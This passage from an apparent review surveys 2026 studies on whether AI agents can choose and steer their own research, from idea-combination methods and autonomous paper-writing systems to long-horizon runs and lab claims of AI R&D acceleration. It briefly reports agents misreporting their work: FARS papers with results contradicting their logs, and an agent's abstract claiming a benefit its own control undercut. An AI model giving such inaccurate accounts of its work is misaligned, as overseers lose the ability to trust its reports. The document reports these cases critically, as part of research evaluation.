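This is plausible as a statement about the average proposal, but the evidence is thin. The matched and unmatched AI proposals differ by just 1.3 points in overall rating, and the 7.6-point difference in expected success is about a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale. The gap between AI and human documents is larger, but the reviewers read abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that its method worked. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered the scores they gave them.

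Expert ratings are a poor guide to this question. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, the ratings barely predicted which proposals would succeed. People in the field are also likely to find an overlooked opportunity unpromising, which may be why they overlooked it. Such opportunities could also be rare. If one unmatched proposal in a hundred were outstanding, a random sample of 48 would contain none 62% of the time.

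Someone would still have to find the rare good proposal, and models cannot yet do this reliably. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

### Searching for directions that researchers overlook

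Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, set out to find departures that make sense. They looked for ideas that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. Two of the team co-founded Tiptree, a company that sells research-discovery tools and funded the work. The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of technique, and software groups these into 273 recurring "idea atoms".
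2. A coherence model learns which atoms tend to appear together in a paper.
3. An availability model learns which atoms tend to appear together in one researcher's body of work. A combination counts as available if it lies close to the past work of several of the 39,791 authors.
4. The software scores all 3.35 million sets of three atoms and keeps the top 300, which Claude Opus 4.7 writes up as short proposals.

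The score is (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability, with both parts on a common scale. At β = 0, the method picks the combinations most like existing papers, and at β = 1 it picks the least available ones, whether or not they make sense. Artiles and colleagues used β = 0.7.

They then asked Claude to choose novel and feasible combinations from the same 273 atoms, and calculated how many truly different ideas each set of 300 was worth:

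| Method | Effective number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude, 300 separate requests | 56.5 |
| Claude, all 300 in one session | 197.9 |
| The new method | 225.2 |
| Random choice | 250.4 |

Much of Claude's narrowness disappeared once it could see its earlier choices, so how varied a model's choices are depends heavily on how people query it. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably makes models' answers more varied.

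Random choice was the most varied, so variety alone does not show that a system chooses well. Ideas also have to suit the people who would work on them. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku wrote one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and some ideas recurred. Giving the directions to different researchers did not solve this, because the average fit fell from 0.765 to 0.594.

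Ten human raters gave the new method's ideas and Claude's ideas the same average quality score, 4.03. Random combinations scored nearly as high, at 3.75. With only ten ideas per method, the test may have been too small to distinguish good combinations from arbitrary ones, or Claude may have made even the arbitrary ones sound reasonable.

A test on past data gives firmer evidence. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and had it rank 1.14 million combinations. They then counted how many of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were in its top 10,000. When the system ranked combinations by coherence alone, 762 were, about 36 times as many as expected by chance.

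Most of these had already appeared together in an older paper. Of the 1,411 that had not, the list based on coherence alone contained 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving unavailability some weight (β = 0.4) raised this to 40, but the number fell to 16 at β = 0.6 and to zero at β = 0.9.

So the method can predict some new combinations, but this doesn't confirm that it finds good ideas nobody would otherwise have had. The test counts only directions that someone took within a year, and the method worked best at a lower β than the one used for the 300 proposals. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest test would take years. The method also can't create new atoms, and people chose the field and how far to move away from familiar work.

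An unusual starting idea may still help a system avoid familiar topics later. Artiles and colleagues gave ten ideas from each method to an automated research system, which refined them, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but eight of the ten finished reports were about it. None of the new method's ten ideas shifted toward interpretability.

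## What happens when the research question is left to the system?

An AI system can choose its own research question and carry it through to a finished paper without further help. The fullest test is the October 2026 study by Fujimura, who gave an agent only a broad research area and reported every evaluation run. In Sakana's workshop test, by contrast, people picked which papers to submit. Fujimura's agent wrote sound papers of limited originality. During development, the topics it chose changed when Fujimura rewrote a sentence or two of the instructions, so it is hard to say how much of the choice was the agent's own.

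### How the agent arrives at a question

The system consists of ordinary commercial agents and written instructions, with no special control code. The research agent, Codex running gpt-6.1-sol, does the study and writes the paper. A critic, gpt-6-astra, comments once on the candidate questions. A reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reruns the finished study from its records. A management agent starts the session and passes messages along but gives no advice.

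The main instructions run to about 7,300 words. They name no field or topic, but include a hint toward societal problems that can be studied with open data. A separate procedure tells the agent how to form a question:

1. It writes down the first three questions that come to mind and labels them obvious. They stay in the running, but can score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later. For each one, it looks for people outside computer science who could now make a judgment that they could not make before. From these it writes at least 12 more questions, with no more than a third from any one technology or field.
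3. It puts every question through six checks.
4. It searches for earlier work on the best five, runs short trials for the best three, and scores all the candidates from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.
5. It sends the best five to the critic, without their scores, and decides which criticisms to accept.
6. It adds up the scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and picks the highest total. Feasibility is not part of the total, but the agent must narrow any question that scores 2 or less on it.

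The six checks cover whether the study needs the new technology, whether anyone has already applied it to this problem, whether the answer follows from definitions alone, whether public records can confirm the AI's judgments, whether the agent can get access to the technology, and whether each possible answer would change somebody's decision. The agent does all the checking and scoring itself, and nothing enforces the rules.

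In the last evaluation run, for example, the agent spent an hour choosing its question. It listed seven technologies and wrote 17 questions. The second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent dropped it because it could not get the software. It chose a question about AlphaEarth, a model that condenses a year of satellite images of each place into an embedding. The question was whether these embeddings help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways. After the critic's comments, the agent made the test harder by requiring the embeddings to add something to public data on terrain, surface water and drainage.

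The first draft reported that the embeddings helped, but scrambled embeddings, which the agent had planned as a control, changed the results by about as much as the real ones. The agent had written a rule for this situation in advance but did not apply it in the abstract. The reviewer caught the omission, and the final paper concludes that a benefit "was not established".

The critic changed how the agent measured or compared things in all five runs, but never which question it chose.

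### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura developed the instructions over 13 earlier runs and changed them each time. These six show how the subjects moved:

| Run | Model | What the instructions set as the area | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-6-sol | Nothing | 2 of 2 about mathematics | A variant of the birthday problem in probability |
| 4 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for it | Silent errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
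| 6 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Document retrieval |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | The same | 9 of 15 about computer systems | Savings from storing intermediate results |
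| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | No set field, with a hint toward societal problems | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |

In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had placed limits of this kind on the run itself, and the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions.

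For run 11, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and invited research on "themes such as discovering societal problems using open data". Of the 15 candidates, 14 were societal questions, compared with none of the 30 from runs 9 and 10, which used the same model. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, especially since runs 9 and 10 had closely resembled each other, with seven matching candidates even though neither run had access to the other.

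It is much less clear which change caused the jump. The new version also included an instruction not to take topics from the agent's resource limits, and it named new readers, the people who work on the problem. Any of these changes could have moved the questions away from computer systems, and an agent told to stay within computer science had little reason to propose a study of drinking water. There was only one run with this version, and Fujimura classified the candidates. Fujimura therefore calls the development runs observations rather than controlled comparisons. A controlled test would run each version several times, change only the one sentence, and have someone classify the questions without knowing which version produced them.

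Fujimura also never tried removing the field without adding the hint. The first run had no set field, but it used a different model and had no procedure for choosing among questions. The agent in that run finished in about 12 minutes, though its limit was three hours.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on the scent trails of ants. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs philosophising about its own nature, though the prompt may have encouraged this by describing the agent's unusual existence in some detail. These are 2025 models that could not run code, but the differences between them suggest that when nobody sets a research area, the subject depends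 largely on the model's own tendencies.

### Five runs, all reported

After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system and registered a plan to count five new runs and exclude the pilot. After three of those runs had finished and Fujimura had seen their results, the plan changed to count the pilot as the first of the five and drop the last planned run. Fujimura reports this as a deviation.

Changing a plan after seeing results can make a system look better than it is. The ratings show little sign of this, since one of the two outside judges later gave the pilot the lowest average score and the other scored it as tied for lowest. But the change may have inflated the completion rate, because it replaced a run that might have failed with one that Fujimura knew had succeeded. Five runs is also a small sample. A system that failed 45% of the time would still complete five in a row about 5% of the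 time.

All five runs produced a paper:

| Run | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Can satellite embeddings pick out places where US tree cover changed within a year? | The corrections tested gave no consistent improvement |
| 15 | How much do published forecast summaries reveal about the chance that several places will pass a temperature threshold together? | Little, unless they include some information about the places jointly |
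| 16 | How should surveyors resample locations to track the diversity of Swiss crops? | Revisiting the same places beat choosing new ones, but predicting no change did better still |
| 17 | How does the choice of training points affect the recovery of small wetlands on a map? | One method helped embeddings find more of them, but the gain did not carry over reliably to other mapping projects |
| 18 | Do satellite embeddings help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways? | Not established |

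The agent worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours on each first draft, and two runs finished less than 20 minutes before their deadline. The logs contain no research advice and no requests for permission. After the start, the agent received only fixed messages, which were used to resume work after an interruption or to pass on the review.

Across the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, all concerning society or the environment. They covered nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but the agent kept returning to the same resources. It listed AlphaEarth in every run and used satellite embeddings in four of the five studies. The last two studies relied on the same US inventory of wetlands. This resembles the convergence that Tang and Yang found across many proposals. Here, though, the procedure accounts for part of it, because few technologies are recent, have freely available outputs,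 and address a problem whose answer can be checked against public records.

Two model judges with no other part in the study, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every paper twice. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse was stricter. Of its ten reviews, three gave a clear yes for a workshop and seven were borderline, and it judged none of the papers good enough for a main conference. Novelty scores averaged 3.0 out of 5 from Gemini and 2.2 from Muse. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the main answer was judged partly predictable from the study's design.

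No human experts have reviewed the papers, although Fujimura plans an evaluation. Experts might well rate the papers' originality lower, since Sinhahajari and colleagues found that model judges rated a model's questions more generously than experts did. Claude Opus 5.5, as the management agent, also drafted Fujimura's account of the study, under Fujimura's direction.

### Two larger efforts

Two other 2026 projects produced far more papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company Analemma ran in public on a wide range of machine-learning topics. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that starts from a problem that an expert sets.

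| | Fujimura's system | FARS | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people specified | A broad area and a procedure for forming questions | Nine starting topics, and limits on the field, cost and type of experiment | A research problem, taken from a published paper with its code |
| What the system chose | The question and the study | Further topics, the hypotheses and the studies | Which weakness to address, and how |
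| Papers | 5 from 5 runs | 166 | 86 from 107 problems |
| Who judged them | Model judges | 55 volunteers, who reviewed 140 papers, and a model judge | Two model judges, and nine people for 33 papers |
| Main result | About workshop level, with low novelty | An average of 3.2 from the volunteers, where 6 means acceptance | Above the acceptance threshold for most papers, according to the model judges, and level with human papers overall, according to the people |

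According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of tools for overseeing AI scientist systems, FARS began on 12 February 2026, ran for 417 hours and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Analemma supplied nine topics, including continual learning and memory in AI agents, and encouraged the system to explore beyond them. One agent read the literature and proposed directions, a second argued against weak ones, and a third accepted, rejected or returned the full proposals. If a proposal kept failing, the system went ahead with the best draft.

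The 166 papers covered 67 topics, and 94 of the papers fell outside the original nine. The largest new topic, AI safety and alignment, had 13 papers, as many as the largest of the starting topics. So the system did not need a person to name each topic, though it had to stay within AI, keep to a computing budget, and avoid experiments that needed people to label data. The 94 papers were spread over 58 new topics, an average of fewer than two papers each, which is closer to sampling a field than to pursuing a line of research in it.

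The volunteers could see the code and logs as well as the papers, and none gave a score above 6 out of 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Reviewers praised the motivation in 57% of the reviews and the novelty in 32%, and criticised the experiments in 93%. They reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, including results that contradicted the logs. FARS was apparently better at finding a reasonable question than at producing enough evidence to answer it. The volunteers did not review human papers under the same rules, so their scores can't be used to compare FARS with human researchers.

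ScientistTwo has less freedom over the question. Nam and colleagues took their 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading AI conferences, so other researchers had already chosen the problem, the data and the method to beat. The system lists the published method's limitations, proposes ways to overcome them, and tests its ideas on part of the data before running full experiments. In one case, the published method improved forecasts by retrieving similar past curves, but it treated each curve as a single block. ScientistTwo split the curves into long-term trends and short-term detail and set separately how much the forecast relied on each. This lowered the average squared error by about 2.5% and improved results on six of the seven datasets.

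Across the 86 successes, the average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

In one project, the system's new method beat the original on five of six measures, but a critic agent traced the improvement to general training settings and not to the new idea. The system did not count that project as a contribution. It also built on its own earlier result in one line of work, improving a method for splitting text into units by 10.9%, then 9.6%, then 8.2%. Throughout, it worked on the problem people had given it.

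Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that ScientistTwo's tasks came with measures a program can score, and that its builders evaluated it themselves. One of the two model judges, ScholarPeer, is also part of the system, which uses its reviews to revise papers. On the 49 successful problems from one conference, two rounds of revision raised the average ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 7.6. The average score from the outside judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, rose only from 5.6 to 5.7, although the share of papers it would accept rose from 49% to 69%.

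The outside judge is a weak test. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on 200 human-written papers. It gave papers that a conference had accepted an average of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The human reviewers' averages were 1.52 points apart. The judge also gave FARS papers an average of 5.00, while the volunteers gave them 3.23.

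The nine human reviewers' ratings are therefore the better evidence for ScientistTwo. They rated its papers as highly as the accepted human papers overall, slightly lower on method and higher on the range of experiments. But they saw only successful projects, which had all started from someone else's well-chosen problem.

### Did the system choose, or did the instructions?

On one reading, Fujimura's agent chose its own questions. It wrote 77, rejected 72 for recorded reasons, and investigated the other five, and nobody approved or vetoed anything. The questions were not in its instructions, and no one could have predicted from those instructions that it would study Swiss crops. FARS also supports this reading, since more than half of its papers were on topics nobody had named.

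On the other reading, the instructions had already largely determined the choice of question. The societal theme was only a hint, yet all 77 questions followed it. The procedure then ruled out any question that lacked a recent technology or public data, and its scoring formula defined a good question. Fujimura had also revised the instructions 13 times after seeing their results, much as Sakana's team changed its prompt after seeing the first batch of ideas. *Argus* (2026), a report on a system in which an expert and agents refine a goal together, says that systems such as The AI Scientist and FARS "share the assumption that the objective is given".

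Both readings understate the model's influence. When Zhang and colleagues gave three agents the same 13 areas of computer science and the same short guidelines, 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies, while 79% of Kimi Code's proposed new methods. Fujimura saw a similar effect in the last development run. After a switch from gpt-6.1-sol to Claude Opus 5.5, with the research area unchanged, 14 of the 15 questions concerned Japanese institutions and data. The earlier model had used neither, although its instructions were also in Japanese. Other parts of the instructions had changed between the runs, so the model may not be the only cause.

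A choice can be real despite outside influence. If a funding agency called for work on societal problems with open data, people would still say that the successful applicant chose the question. By that standard, Fujimura's agent chose its questions within an area that a person chose, as Fujimura also concludes. Fujimura writes that leaving the question to the AI makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable".

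But the agent often returned to the same satellite data, so its choice was narrower than 77 candidates suggest. An applicant can also decide that the call is misguided and apply elsewhere. Fujimura's agent was free to ignore the hint but never did, and ScientistTwo could not exchange its problem for a better one.

AI systems may not need a long procedure to choose a research question. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a scope but no scientific ideas. In some cases the scope was a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimisation. The agents chose the problems in every run and produced material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they had not yet reviewed most of the material, so it is too early to say whether the agents chose problems worth solving.

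## How long can a system direct its own research?

An AI system can keep working on a research task for days or weeks, but in the long runs that researchers documented in 2026, agents often ran out of good directions early. In the longest of these runs, people had to supply new ones.

Finishing a long task takes less judgment than steering a research programme. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, describe an agent system that spent 23 hours improving a program that detects insults. It ran 74 cycles of experiments without human help and raised the program's score from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. Each cycle drew on earlier results, but the goal and the scoring method stayed the same. In a research programme, an early result may show that the question was badly put or that the best move is to throw away a week's work, and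 researchers have to recognise this without a score to guide them.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of how much work AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

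The 27 hours are human working time, so a model that finishes such a task in two hours gets the same credit as one that takes two days. People also write each task's goal and a way to check the answer, so the horizon measures the ability to finish long tasks and is little evidence of the ability to choose a research direction. At the current rate of growth, horizons would reach six months of full-time human work, or about 1,040 hours, in roughly 19 months, but people would still have set the goals of those tasks.

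The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could become anything from about 12 to 62.

METR also tested models on some tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is closer to setting a research direction than most software tasks are, because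 the designer has to decide what is worth measuring.

### A loop that keeps only improvements

Many long runs use a version of autoresearch, a simple loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. A person describes the problem and chooses a score. The agent changes the code, trains a model briefly and checks the score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

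The loop can run all night without supervision, but it can also get stuck. Suppose an agent may change the size of a network or its learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the network at each step. The four possible designs have these accuracies:

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 70% (start) | 68% |
| Large network | 66% | 80% |

The agent tries a large network, gets 66% and undoes the change. It then tries a low learning rate, gets 68% and undoes that too. The best design combines both changes, but each one alone lowers the score, so the rule doesn't let the agent keep either. A researcher who suspected that large networks need a lower learning rate would accept the temporary drop in score.

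The agent could make both changes at once, but 20 possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so it would need some reason to pick the right combination. Searching by keeping only changes that bring an immediate improvement is called greedy hill-climbing, and Sakana's developers gave it as one reason for bringing people back into The Agentic Scientist.

### Ten weeks on one design

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) ran a loop of this kind for about ten weeks. Their agent designed a vision transformer, a type of network that classifies images. Most vision transformers compare parts of an image with one another, but this one could compare only channels, the separate features the network computes across the image, so the agent could not rely on standard recipes. It proposed one change at a time, wrote the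 code, submitted the training job and recorded the result. The run covered roughly a hundred experiments and used about 2,400 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors used to train AI models).

The first 63 experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per change kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
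| 7 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14 to 42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |
| The next 21, after people widened the agent's options | 8 of 21 | 0.19 |

The first change raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08%, about four fifths of the total gain on this dataset. The agent added a standard type of layer that the starting design lacked, which only required changing a setting. Later gains were much smaller. The agent kept one change that improved accuracy by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000, which could easily be luck. The last 12 of the 42 experiments in the first phase all failed.

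People then ended the plateau by giving the agent access to scientific papers and code repositories, letting it rewrite the network's code more freely, and requiring it to cite an earlier result for each proposal or label the proposal a guess. The share of experiments that changed the code, and not just a setting, rose from 5% to 76%. By the log's figures, the 21 experiments after these changes added 1.49 points in total, compared with 0.31 for the 21 before them.

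The language model was the same before and after the changes, so Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the model's ability. That seems right for this run, though all the changes came at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. This was also only one run, and the plateau might have ended differently with another model or problem.

The rule for keeping changes left the agent with one current design and no way to develop a rival alongside it, which explains much of its caution but not all of it. After a bold idea failed, the agent made safe proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, it found one useful change and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. During this stretch, the agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different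 operator family", but it then proposed another variation.

The agent also failed to notice when its earlier conclusions no longer held. On CIFAR-10, it had found that training worked better without Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images. Mixup helped on a dataset with 100 categories, but the agent carried over its old settings and retested them only after people told it to. This is a small example of a general problem in long research programmes, where a choice that was right early on may later be wrong.

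The agent worked for ten weeks but directed itself for much shorter stretches. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, including the opening brief and the decision to stop. People chose when to move to harder data, pointed out a later plateau, and suggested five directions for the final phase, all of which the agent adapted. They also spent an hour or two a day watching for breakdowns.

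### Six days on an open question

An agent in a loop like this has a score to follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for.

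Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, and a separate budget for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering themselves, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The research was much weaker. The original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so the problems began when the agents had to decide what to do with the results.

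Both agents committed too early. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods showed some promise. It never tried the other two properly. The other agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small experiments. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

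A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started again with a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but neither did, and both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

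They did produce a few minor findings that interested the original authors. In one, a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not start to misbehave more broadly, although earlier work had shown that training on harmful answers themselves can cause this.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The set-up may have pushed the agents towards negative results, because they had to submit a paper and could not report failure. A software bug reset the agents' sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

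A rerun of the data question suggests that the model and the software were not the main cause. With GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, the agent again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing the paper. It did find real data of the right kind, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial examples. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

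### Writing down a researcher's taste

If agents lack a good sense of direction, a researcher could try to write one down for them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, for a project on a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way around obstacles. The autoresearch-style loop they used first had drifted towards small refinements of the current best design.

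The new system added a step before each experiment in which an agent had to record a prediction and state what result would count against it. Nobody could change this record afterwards. The system also added a database of one researcher's values, opinions and habits of reasoning, which agents consulted for advice at four points, such as when choosing the next experiment or deciding which pattern in the results to examine.

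Zhang and colleagues ran the loop twice across eleven lines of research, once with the database and once without. In both versions, about three quarters of the agents' hypotheses proved false in the agents' own tests, and the agents did not settle into just refining the best solution so far. The version without the database trained the best controller, but only the version with it explored ways to adapt the robot's behaviour after training. Agents with the database also applied lessons from one line of research to others, while those without it had to rediscover them.

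The researcher's recorded taste changed what the system investigated but did not improve the best trained result, so a comparison of final scores would have missed its influence on the agenda. The study provides weaker evidence on how to prevent drift. Both versions kept the fixed predictions, so only the comparison with the earlier loop suggests that the predictions helped. Each version was also run only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. People had defined the lines of research, the training conditions and the score, so neither version could move to a different problem.

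### Better than the best expert on a fixed problem

In other tests from the same year, agents look like excellent researchers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research taste separately from coding skill. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. There were eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU. The model could see each attempt's score on practice data, but the final result came from a hidden test.

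Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same limits, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score, a model with that multiplier would need about 17. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the model refused one of the eight tasks. Still, it was more efficient than the best expert, and its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for a person.

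Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results sooner.

The models also had weaknesses that would matter in a longer programme. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea halfway through.

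None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known techniques. But the human submissions had no new components either, so their absence is as much evidence about the tasks as about the models. Getting a good result within 40 GPU-hours may not require a new method.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, reached a similar view from a larger set of tests. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, with time limits of two to 12 hours. Each task supplied a working but deliberately poor program to improve. The models were good at writing code that ran correctly, but less good at finding a strong approach early. Model judges rated only three of the 252 best attempts, one per model for each task, as truly novel. The paper describes current agents as "engineering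 optimizers" rather than fully autonomous researchers.

Their memory tests are more relevant to long programmes, because a system that directs its own research has to learn from earlier projects. Within a task, notes from previous attempts usually helped, though they could also pass on a wrong conclusion or keep the agent working on a mediocre solution. When the researchers gave models experience from other tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017.

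### How both sets of results can be true

Improvements in newer models don't fully explain the gap between Opus 5.5's strong TasteVal result and the two rejected papers. The older Opus 4.8, which wrote those papers, had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, not far below the best expert. It was nearly as efficient as a leading researcher on fixed problems, but its work on open ones was far below the standard of a good paper. Opus 5.5 might do better on open questions, but its TasteVal result doesn't show whether it would.

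The decisions left to the agents explain more of the gap. In TasteVal, people had chosen the problem, and scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes, so an agent soon found out if its idea was bad. In the open-ended test, the agents had to choose the data, decide what evidence would answer the question and judge when they had enough. A small experiment could fail because the idea was wrong or because the experiment was too weak, and the agents repeatedly assumed that the idea was wrong.

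Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The agents knew that a score existed but not how it was calculated, so they had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people in the same position. Even so, the multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if agents rely partly on a clear score to direct their work.

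The two tests also use different standards of comparison. TasteVal compares a model with an expert who has the same 40 GPU-hours on a new problem. The open-ended test compares six days of an agent's work with a paper that took researchers months. A system could therefore outperform the expert in TasteVal and still fall short of the paper in the open-ended test.

Neither test covers choosing what to study. Jaffe and Sherburn leave out problem selection, and Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions. The closest evidence comes from Baig and colleagues, who found that models still matched experienced researchers' preferences between proposals less often than other researchers did.

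### What the laboratories report

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that their models were contributing to their own research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic's June post *When AI Builds Itself* cited as part of its evidence Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety and capability report on the model does not mention this contribution.

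Neither the weeks saved on a planned training job nor the high success rate in coding sessions establishes that agents decide what the companies investigate. A model can speed up a job it didn't choose, and the success rate shows that Claude can do what its users want, even when they describe it loosely.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. In November, METR published a study based on much greater access. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study's main result was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the speed-up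 was probably due to AI doing research and development.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Research could speed up a lot while people still chose every direction, so even an exact figure for the speed-up would not show who directs the research. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time choosing directions and the rest pursuing them. If agents made only the second part 2.7 times as fast, the whole would take 0.2 + 0.8 / 2.7, or about half, of the original time.

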